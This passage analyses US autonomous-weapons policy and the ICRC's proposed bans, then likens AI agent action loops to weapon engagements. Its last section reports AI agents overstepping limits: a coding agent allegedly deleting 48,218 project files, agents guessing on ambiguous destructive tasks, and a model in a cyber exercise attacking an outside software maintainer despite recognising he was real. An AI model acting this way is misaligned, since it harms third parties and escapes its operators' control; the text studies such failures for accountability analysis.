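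The AGORA text of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The duty also applies to any successor to the directive. Congress gets a record of each waiver but no chance to object beforehand, and the weapon could kill people before the notice arrives.

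### Mines, cyber operations and targeting software

The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities. Mines are the strangest omission, since they select and engage targets without an operator. Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that several other policies already govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement.

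The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. This exclusion probably covers software such as Maven, which recommends targets but doesn't fire on them, even though it may do most of the target identification. CSIS proposes to change this by treating the "AI-enabled kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. The term refers to the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike.

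The proposal addresses a real weakness. The directive requires even semi-autonomous weapons to be tested and to use data sources that the relevant staff can understand and audit. A similar rule for targeting software might have led someone to ask how old the entry for the school in Minab was. But the change alone would not involve the senior officials. As long as an operator selected each target from the software's list, the whole chain would still be semi-autonomous and so exempt from their review. To require that review, the Pentagon would also have to move its line from selection towards identification.

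AI agents may be even harder to classify under the directive. Just Security cites the company Scale AI, which uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out several steps of an operation. Such an agent might only propose courses of action to a commander, but its proposals could determine which targets the commander considers. It isn't clear which of the directive's categories, if any, would apply.

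### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. The directive also provides a procedure for approving weapons that need no operator once activated, and that procedure would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack.

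The required judgment can come well before the attack. The senior officials who review a design consider the judgment it allows in the "planning and employment processes" that its makers envisage. A commander could satisfy the standard by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target, and then not intervene again. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's surroundings.

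Ten years later, a Defense Department official described the policy very differently. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes the official as saying the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 version doesn't contain this claim, and its definitions conflict with it.

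The official may have been describing practice rather than policy. Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the department has not directly denied it. Or the official may have counted a person who activates a weapon as being in the loop. Either way, anyone who took the statement literally would think the policy forbids weapons that it allows if three officials approve them.

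The same official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command. That is reassuring if the operator examined the target, but an operator who only switched the weapon on would, by this account, be responsible for a choice they never saw, and could end up in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

A flexible standard is useful because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town need different amounts of human involvement. In an inquiry, though, investigators can establish whether an operator selected the bus but have no test for whether the level of judgment was appropriate. The senior reviewers could supply one by writing down, for each weapon they approve, which decisions people must make and what those people need to know. Someone else would have to do this for weapons exempt from senior review.

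### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed.

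The memorandum doesn't specify whether to move the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its paragraph on accountability makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but doesn't mention attacks on the wrong target.

In February the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute, partly over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The directive's definitions affect what a restriction on that use would cover. Under them, a model that finds, identifies and ranks targets for an operator to select is part of a semi-autonomous system, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't cover it.

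The White House memorandum limits what suppliers can do in such disputes. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Because a supplier could not switch off its model if it objected to how the military was using it, limits on delegation would have to come mainly from the military's own rules or from Congress.

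A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident in an allied country, to get that country to restrict or end American use of its bases. Horowitz, who has left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, but he wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

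The Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase from weapons to planning, which could include targeting software. But like the directive, the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would consist of, so the phrase would become law without a definition. The bill's requirement to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress is more concrete.

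The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The department may have issued one without publishing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex. For now, outsiders can assess only the 2023 version. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising its forces around these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by October 2027.

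### The directive and the four accountability questions

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires an operator to select the target of a semi-autonomous weapon. With an autonomous weapon, people decide only whether to approve it, whether to use it, and within what limits. The directive does not require a person to identify the target in either case, so a commander may control an attack without knowing enough to judge it.

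Commanders limit the time and area in which the weapon can select targets, but the directive sets no maximum for either. It also doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that select people as targets. Those weapons don't qualify for the exemptions, so they need the senior reviews or a waiver.

The directive does most to ensure that people understand the weapon. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training, and displays must clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Such displays could have helped the Patriot director whose order to prepare the launchers became an order to fire. But operators have no right to a minimum time to decide, to information from a source other than the machine, or to an estimate of how often its flags will be right where they are fighting. Operator-supervised weapons must let someone intervene before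 the damage becomes unacceptable. For other weapons, the department's AI principles require only a way to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, and they set no deadline tied to the attack in progress.

Records of the decision to field a weapon should be good, because the directive calls for written grounds for exemptions and names the offices that approve everything else. Records of individual attacks are less certain. AI methods and data sources must be auditable, but no provision specifically requires a log of who selected a target, when, and from which image. The 2012 directive required the operator's display to give "traceable feedback on system status", and the 2023 version replaced "traceable" with "transparent". Investigators looking into the bus could probably learn who had approved the drone, but whether they could learn who had selected the bus would depend on what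 the designers had chosen to record.

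## The ICRC's position: what the user must know before activation

The directive classifies weapons by who selects their targets, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from what the person activating a weapon can know about the strikes that will follow. The ICRC is the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions. It can't bind any army, but many states share its definition of an autonomous weapon, and it wants them to write its conclusions into a treaty.

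### From "critical functions" to two bans

The ICRC held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and 2016. In those years it called selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon, to separate them from functions such as navigation. Its 2016 working definition used "select" broadly, to include searching for, identifying and tracking a target. The phrase "critical functions" was still in use in September 2025, when diplomats in Geneva were discussing ICRC wording on them, according to *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025).

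In May 2021 the ICRC moved from definitions to recommendations, proposing two bans and a set of limits. That December the ICRC (2021) urged states to achieve "tangible results" towards binding rules within a year. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general asked for finished rules by 2026. The ICRC's October 2025 position paper keeps the 2021 recommendations and sets out the legal reasoning for them. The ICRC reissued the paper that December with a summary and minor edits.

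### What sets the weapon off

The ICRC defines a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, a match between its sensor data and a target profile triggers the use of force. The sensors may measure heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals, and the weapon doesn't need to contain AI. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an ICRC briefing, says users probably won't know "who or what will be struck, or when and where".

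Suppose the commander in the convoy case releases the drone at 14:10 with permission to fire at anything that matches. The commander knows the type of vehicle, the stretch of road and the deadline, but does not know whether the first missile will hit the lead vehicle at 14:31, the last one at 14:50 or the bus. If the commander instead watches the video and picks a vehicle at 14:31, the target and the time are settled before launch, even though the drone and the missile are the same.

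Mines count as autonomous weapons under this test. A pressure mine senses weight, and its target profile is anything heavy enough. The ICRC also counts certain loitering munitions, the guns that defend ships against missiles, and active protection systems, which shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle.

The definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target. The paper also does not cover software that helps people decide, which the ICRC addressed in a separate submission to the UN secretary-general in 2025.

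Both exclusions have borderline cases. If a missile locks on after launch, a match with a target profile triggers the strike even though the pilot had a particular target in mind, so it is unclear whether the target was "pre-defined". As with the scattered tanks, the answer should depend on whether the weapon can distinguish the chosen target from a similar one nearby.

The exclusion of decision-support software matters more. In one version of the strike on the bus, a classifier labels the bus an armoured vehicle and the commander fires at it. The commander knows when and where the missile will strike and is wrong only about what it will hit. The ICRC's proposed rules for autonomous weapons would not cover that strike. They also would not cover the strike on the school in Minab, even if Maven recommended it.

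### From human judgment to tight limits

The legal argument has five steps:

1. The law of war places its duties on people. A commander or combatant has to judge whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgment.
2. The judgment depends on circumstances, including what the target is, who is near it and what destroying it would achieve at that moment.
3. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the target, time or place, and so can't judge the strikes one by one.
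4. The user therefore has to judge them all in advance. At activation, they must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They have to allow for changes that they can reasonably foresee.
5. Nobody can do this for an open-ended range of strikes, so strict limits must reduce the number of possible outcomes.

The fourth step depends on when an attack begins. Lawyers dispute whether that is when someone activates the weapon or when a target triggers it, and ten strikes by one drone could be ten attacks or one. The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. If an attack began only when a target triggered the weapon, the rules would apply when no person was deciding anything. The ICRC also points to a 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several rules about attacks from the moment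 soldiers lay the mine.

If each strike is judged separately, a commander can't excuse a bad one by pointing to the success of the rest. The ICRC makes an exception for weighing military advantage when the strikes are part of one larger attack. If drones are sent to destroy radars as part of an assault on an air-defence network, the commander may consider how much destroying each radar contributes to the assault.

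The ICRC requires users to predict the weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". This softens the fourth step, which would forbid almost everything if read literally, because every sensor makes mistakes. The ICRC gives no figure for reasonable certainty, and the directive gives none for an acceptable risk of unintended engagements.

A figure shows how demanding the step is. Suppose a state accepts a 1% chance that the weapon will attack any civilian vehicle at all. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of civilian vehicles, fires on every flag and makes its errors independently, then the number *N* of civilian vehicles it may encounter is:

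*N* ≤ ln(0.99) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

For the detector in the earlier examples, with *f* at 5%, the result is 0.2, so the area can contain no civilian vehicles. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the limit rises to ten. That fiftyfold improvement would let the drone operate on the commander's quiet stretch of road, which has two civilian vehicles, but not in a town. Keeping civilians out of the weapon's reach is more effective than almost any realistic improvement in the software.

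Under the ICRC's reading, sending an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. So is activating the weapon without knowing whether anything other than its target could trigger it. On this reading, a commander who activates the weapon without asking about false alarms has already broken the law, although convicting that commander of a war crime would still require proof of intent or knowledge.

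The fourth step moves the whole legal judgment to a time before the attack. This is in tension with the duty to take precautions, which continues during an attack, and with the ICRC's view that instructions issued beforehand are not enough by themselves. The ICRC tries to resolve this tension by requiring supervision wherever it is feasible. Where it isn't, the weapon must destroy or disable itself once it has served its purpose, but this doesn't protect passengers on a bus that arrives before then.

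### Unpredictable weapons

The first proposed ban covers weapons whose functioning and effects a user can't adequately understand, predict and explain. Nobody can carry out the fourth step with such a weapon, however small the area. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. Its clearest example is a system that goes on learning after activation and so may apply force in ways its user never foresaw. The ban would also cover some swarms, because the drones' interactions produce behaviour that none of them shows alone.

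How much else the ban would cover depends on how treaty drafters define "explain". Engineers can measure how often a frozen classifier errs, and in what conditions, but often can't explain why it gave a particular image its label. If the rule requires an explanation for each label, it would prohibit most modern image recognition in autonomous weapons. The ICRC says users must understand how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, and how the weapon might fail where they intend to use it, which suggests that knowing when and how often the classifier errs would be enough. But the paper also lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without exempting those that have stopped learning.

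### Weapons triggered by people

The second ban covers weapons designed or used to target people directly. A person's legal status can change within seconds and often depends on intention, which a sensor can't measure. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them is still legally protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy counts as taking part in the fighting and loses that protection until the theft is over. Signals are ambiguous too. Belgium and France are among the states that interpret a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

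The user can't know at activation which person will trigger the weapon or what that person will intend. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations. If a force released many of these weapons and they could not recognise people who were surrendering or wounded, the attack might also breach the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

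One could object that artillery also kills soldiers whom nobody has examined individually. The ICRC would answer that an artillery crew chooses a place and time and can assess who is there, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon can't. Soldiers also misread gestures, and the ICRC acknowledges that these judgments are complex even for people. Better software could weaken its claim that machines can't reliably interpret such signals. The first step of the argument would be unaffected, because it assigns the judgment to people regardless of how well a machine could make it.

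There is also an ethical reason, though the 2025 paper does not discuss ethics. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who objected that anti-personnel weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

The ban depends on what triggers the weapon, regardless of who dies. A drone that searches for tanks targets an object, so it would remain legal even if it couldn't detect that a tank's crew were surrendering.

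### Limits on the remaining weapons

A weapon that passes both tests would still be subject to limits, each of which makes the judgment at activation more manageable. The commander's order in the convoy case comes close to meeting them:

| Limit | How it helps the user | The 14:10 order |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Their legal status rarely changes between activation and strike | Met: armoured vehicles |
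| Area | There are fewer places to check | Ten kilometres of road |
| Duration | Less can change | Until 15:00 |
| Scale | One misjudgment leads to fewer strikes | Three missiles |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Less can trigger the weapon by mistake or suffer nearby harm | Not met: a lorry and a bus |
| Supervision, with the means to intervene in time, as far as feasible | Someone can respond to the unexpected | Met only if someone watches and the link holds |

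The order fails because the road is open to traffic. The commander would have to close it, wait, or choose each vehicle in person.

The limit on target type is needed because a target's legal status can change. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a target profile that describes the sound, shape and course of an enemy submarine. But a profile that describes utility trucks taken over by soldiers would also fit trucks in which civilians are fleeing.

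Older treaties contain versions of most of these limits. A 1907 convention required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 1996 protocol added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long landmines could stay active. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each detects and engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Most states decided that such limits had failed to protect civilians from anti-personnel landmines, and in 1997 they banned those mines.

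According to the ICRC, armies already follow many of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons except mines. That makes the limits look easy to accept, but practice is moving away from them, and the ICRC itself warns about offensive loitering munitions and a widening range of targets.

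### Five weapons under two sets of rules

Despite their nearly identical definitions, the ICRC and the Pentagon treat particular weapons differently:

| Case | DoD Directive 3000.09 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Outside the directive | A simple autonomous weapon; banned if people trigger it, otherwise limited |
| Ship-defence gun in automatic mode | Autonomous with operator supervision; exempt from senior review when defending a crewed ship from urgent attacks by equipment | Autonomous; acceptable within the limits, ideally with an operator who can stop it |
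| Radar-hunting munition that finds its own target | Autonomous; needs two senior reviews or a waiver | Autonomous; only against military radars, within the other limits |
| Homing missile | Semi-autonomous if it engages a target the operator selected, or if crews use procedures that maximise the chance of this | Not autonomous if it locks on to a pre-defined target; unclear if it searches after launch |
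| Target-recommendation software | Probably outside, because it isn't a weapon | Outside the paper, because it supports a human decision |

The largest difference is that the directive leaves mines to other policies, whereas the ICRC uses them as its main evidence of what happens when a sensor's reading determines whom a weapon kills.

For the weapons in the middle rows, US policy and the ICRC's proposal differ more in what they allow than in what they classify as autonomous. If the radar-hunting munition is classified as autonomous, US policy requires a procedure in which three officials could approve it for use near an airport whose radar resembles a military one, whereas under the ICRC's proposal nobody could authorise that use.

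The two positions agree in the last row, where a person selects targets from a list that software has drawn up. The general law of war still applies, but neither set of rules specifies what that person must know about the list.

### Whether existing law is enough

Several military powers reject new binding rules. According to JURIST, at the UN arms conference in November 2026 Russia argued that the law of war already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia had earlier insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

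These states can use the ICRC's own argument against a treaty. If the limits follow from existing law, a treaty would only repeat it, and if they don't, states would be giving up weapons they may lawfully use. The ICRC accepts part of this. It considers its recommendations grounded in existing rules and thinks a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already impose many of the limits. But states disagree about what the rules require, and each reviews its own weapons, whereas a treaty would give them a common interpretation. The American directive, for example, allows weapons that the ICRC would ban, so at least one leading power derives much looser limits from the same law.

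The majority of governments at the conference made a simpler reply, that nobody designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions.

A harder objection is that an autonomous weapon might one day harm fewer civilians in a town than the artillery it would replace. The duty to minimise civilian harm would then favour the weapon, but the ICRC's limit on the situations in which such weapons may be used would prohibit it. The ICRC argues that the same duty may instead require a commander to use a slower weapon, if that would let a person intervene and reduce the harm. Armies rarely publish the error rates that would settle the matter. Until they do, a flat rule has the advantage that outsiders can check whether an army followed it.

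The ICRC also argues for acting early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995 before armies had fielded either, and both bans worked. Anti-personnel mines were already in use when states banned them, and some military powers have refused to give them up. Autonomous weapons resemble mines more than lasers in that armies already have them and want more. The comparison supports acting soon, but it also suggests a ban would now be only partly effective.

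According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey declared on the last day of the UN expert talks that nothing in the final report should restrict legitimate research or require states to share source code or training data. The ICRC notes that earlier bans on anti-personnel weapons did not prevent armies from developing versions for use against equipment. This answers Turkey's concern about research better than its concern about secrecy, because outsiders can't easily test whether a weapon is predictable without access to its software.

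### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

In 2023, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

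The *Rolling text* (December 2025) of the GGE on LAWS describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The ICRC's definition omits "identify". This difference could matter for mines, because a pressure plate detects weight without identifying anything.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) assessed the next draft in August. The ICRC called its definition workable and asked states to keep four elements:

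- a ban on using these weapons if their users can't anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires
- a requirement for human judgment and control, with detailed measures for carrying it out
- testing in realistic and varied conditions
- requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The draft thus contained much of the first ban. It did not ban weapons that target people, and the drafters had removed an earlier restriction to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC proposed wording to add both. Its reasons for banning anti-personnel weapons included the risk that police forces might adopt them and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. To support the restriction on targets, it gave the example of a civilian bus that had briefly carried soldiers, much like the one in the valley.

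By 4 September, more than 70 states had backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and above all to keep the paragraph on the human role. A day later, the group adopted its final report by consensus, as a United Nations transcript shows. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, put the number of countries at 128 and reported that the text defined lethal autonomous weapons.

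Agreement on a definition is progress after more than a decade of talks, but it required concessions. Løvold calls the report "heavily watered-down" and blames the United States and Russia. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but judged it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

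### What the Review Conference decided in November 2026

The ICRC and the UN secretary-general had renewed their appeal in August, warning that the risks had "intensified", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Early in the conference week, a clear majority of states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen wanted it within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

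Løvold describes how the proposed mandate narrowed. By Thursday evening, delegates had qualified it so that the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". The mandate thus incorporated the argument that existing law is enough. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", the two-part structure of the ICRC's proposal. By 3:30 a.m., that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone.

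JURIST reports that the expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Thöni has a point, because the group's previous task was only to formulate elements. But the new mandate doesn't commit any state to the ICRC's two bans or its limits, and the states that weakened the text can do so again. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to seek them elsewhere. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so a separate treaty could attract many members. It would not bind states that refused to join, which could include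 the United States and Russia.

### Judgment at activation and the missing record

The ICRC's position answers the question about the machine's limits better than it answers the other three accountability questions. It restricts what an autonomous weapon may attack, where, for how long, how often and in what surroundings, whereas the directive mostly leaves these choices to commanders. The ICRC gives no maximum for area, time or number of strikes, so an army could still set generous limits.

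Under the ICRC's position, a person must decide whether to activate the weapon. That person need not identify each target but must judge in advance everything the weapon might hit. Responsibility therefore falls on whoever releases the weapon within a given set of limits, much as it did in the four versions of the strike on the bus.

The ICRC also demands more knowledge from the user than the directive does. The user must understand how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect the sensors, and what else in the area could set the weapon off. A training certificate would not show that the user knows this, because these conditions change with the place and the day. The ICRC's demand for timely intervention is weaker, since it applies only as far as feasible.

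The ICRC says little about what records users should keep. The 2025 paper leaves the difficulty of holding users to account outside its scope and refers readers to the SIPRI study by Bo and colleagues. The UN draft's traceability requirement came closer to addressing records, but it concerned how the weapon works, not what its user knew. The ICRC's own argument suggests which record to keep. If the lawfulness of every strike depends on a judgment at activation, the user could write down that judgment before releasing the weapon: the target profile and its measured error rate, the expected civilian traffic, the area and hours, and the reasons for thinking that nothing else would trigger it. An inquiry into the strike on the bus could then compare the commander's estimate of the traffic with what was on the road.

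## The action loop of an AI agent compared with an engagement

When a company tells an AI agent to delete its unused files, a person gives a general description, and the software finds the files that fit it and deletes them. The ICRC worries about the same situation in an engagement, where the stakes are much higher.

The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On each pass through the loop, the agent observes, decides, acts and reads the result.

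### Cleaning up a company's storage

Suppose a company keeps 40,000 files in cloud storage, and an administrator tells an agent to delete the unused ones. The agent requests a list of the files and the date each was last opened. It works out what "unused" might mean, perhaps that nobody has opened the file for a year, and sorts the files by that rule. Next it sends the storage service a delete command. The service returns errors for a few hundred files because another program has locked them, so the agent has to skip them, try again later or remove the locks.

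| Stage | Convoy case | Storage task |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The drone's cameras pick up five moving objects | The agent lists 40,000 files |
| Identification | Three turn out to be armoured vehicles | The agent judges which files are unused |
| Commitment | The commander or the software settles on firing | The agent issues the delete command |
| Terminal guidance | The missiles steer onto the vehicles | The service carries out the command, and the agent handles errors |

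The last row is the loosest match, because a missile's seeker only corrects the missile's course, while an agent that removes a lock has made a new decision. The lock may have been there because someone needed the file.

A command that reaches the wrong files is more like a stray missile. In September 2026 a developer alleged that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK gave the cause in its headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a folder that redirects to another location, so a delete command that follows one can erase files outside the folder it names. If that explanation is right, the agent may have chosen a folder that was safe to delete and still erased the project's files. The developer has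 since deleted the Reddit post that made the allegation.

### From ReAct to current agents

The loop goes back to a method that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, tried out on a Google language model. At each step *t*, the model receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ. It bases the choice on its context, the record of everything that has happened so far:

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

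ReAct also let the model write thoughts between actions. A thought becomes part of the context and can influence later choices, but it changes nothing outside the model. In the storage task, "these look like old backups" is a thought. Even if it is wrong, no file is lost until the agent takes an action, such as running the delete command.

The agents of 2022 could do little damage. When answering questions, the model that Yao and colleagues tested could only search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. It beat agents trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in a text-based game of household tasks and by 10 in a simulated web shop. In a sample of its wrong answers to questions, 47% came from reasoning errors, which included repeating the same steps.

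Agents now have more powerful tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. In an engagement, these roughly correspond to search, identification and everything from commitment onwards. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

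In a later report analysing about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic says the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool.

### "Unused" as a target profile

The comparison with an engagement is closest at the identification step. The description "unused" replaces a list of files that somebody has chosen, just as a target profile replaces a list of vehicles. Suppose half of the 40,000 files are disposable, and the agent's rule is as accurate as the detector in the earlier examples. The agent would flag 19,000 disposable files and 1,000 that the company needs.

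The date on a file can't show why nobody has opened it. An emergency backup may go untouched for years, and so may a contract the company must legally keep. Both fit the description as well as an abandoned draft does. They differ from the draft because of the company's plans and duties, much as the status of the bus depended on who was using it.

In one respect the administrator has delegated more than the drone's commander did. Engineers fix a weapon's target profile before launch, so a commander can ask what it contains. An administrator who types "unused" leaves the agent to set its own target profile during the task by deciding what counts as unused.

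A careful agent would ask what the word means. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether agents do this on 69 software operations tasks, using instructions that left something important open. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents guessed when the target was unclear. They were barely more cautious when a mistake would affect more of the system, and they overstepped most often on the live operations that are hardest to undo. Anthropic's figures are more encouraging. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 13% of its stops are to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Both findings can be true, because the number of questions an agent asks doesn't show how many it should have asked.

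The test for commitment used for weapons also works here. If the agent deletes without asking, the administrator has committed only to a rule, and the software commits to deleting each file. Requiring approval may change less than it seems to, because a command can contain a rule, such as "delete everything in this folder older than a year". *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that a system can require approval for an exact command without being able to tell which files the command will delete, or whether the user approved each deletion. Listing all 20,000 files by name in the command would formally solve this, but hardly anyone would read the list.

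*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files. Deletions made up 39% of them, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. The study concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call will do to files. Its sample contains only reports of harm, so it can't show how often agents harm files.

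### Many commitments in one task

The drone over the valley can fire three missiles. An agent may act hundreds of times in one task, and small error rates add up. If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then over *n* steps:

chance of at least one error = 1 − *p*ⁿ

With 100 steps, each 99.5% likely to be right, the chance is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%.

| Each step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
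|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% of the time | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 99.9% of the time | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 99.99% of the time | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A fivefold improvement in reliability therefore allows a task five times as long at the same risk. An administrator who checked any single step would almost always find it correct and could reasonably, but wrongly, expect the whole task to be fine.

The calculation overstates the danger in some ways. Many steps only read data, and if 40 of the 100 change anything, the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 18%. Agents also read the result of each action and can correct some mistakes, which a missile can't do after it hits.

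The formula's weakest assumption is that errors are independent. An agent that settles on a bad definition of "unused" at the third step will apply it to every file afterwards. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, warn that simple errors can compound over many steps if no user intervenes. The formula describes scattered errors, but a mistaken definition calls for a single early check, before anything is deleted.

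That check is also the best use of the administrator's attention, since few people would think hard about each of 100 approvals.

### Choosing the means as well as the object

The commander in the convoy case chose the weapon along with the area and the deadline, but an agent often picks its own method. To get rid of unused files, it could delete them one at a time or write a program that deletes them in bulk. It could also change a setting so that the storage service deletes old files every night. If it lacked permission, it might find a colleague's password in one of the files and use it. The administrator's instruction rules out none of these methods, and a better definition of "unused" wouldn't either.

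An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how far an AI agent can stray in choosing its means. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with a simulated network as its target. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone outside the exercise, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to attack people outside the exercise, but it did so as a way to reach its goal.

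Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. They added more and more information that the maintainer was real and had no connection to the exercise, but the attack rate did not fall. When they asked the model separately whether an attack would harm a real person, the same information made it more likely to say yes.

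The replays covered one kind of task, so they don't give a rate for office work. They do separate identifying a person's status from acting on it, which the debate about weapons tends to treat as one thing. The model could give the right answer about the person's status and attack anyway, even though better identification is supposed to prevent wrongful attacks. Sparrow's imaginary aircraft that bombed surrendering soldiers had the same fault. A user who writes "don't touch anything that belongs to other people" has given the agent a relevant fact and an instruction, but has not made the act impossible. Taking away the tool would make it impossible because, as Stein notes, tools define the set of actions an agent can take.

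### Actions that someone can undo

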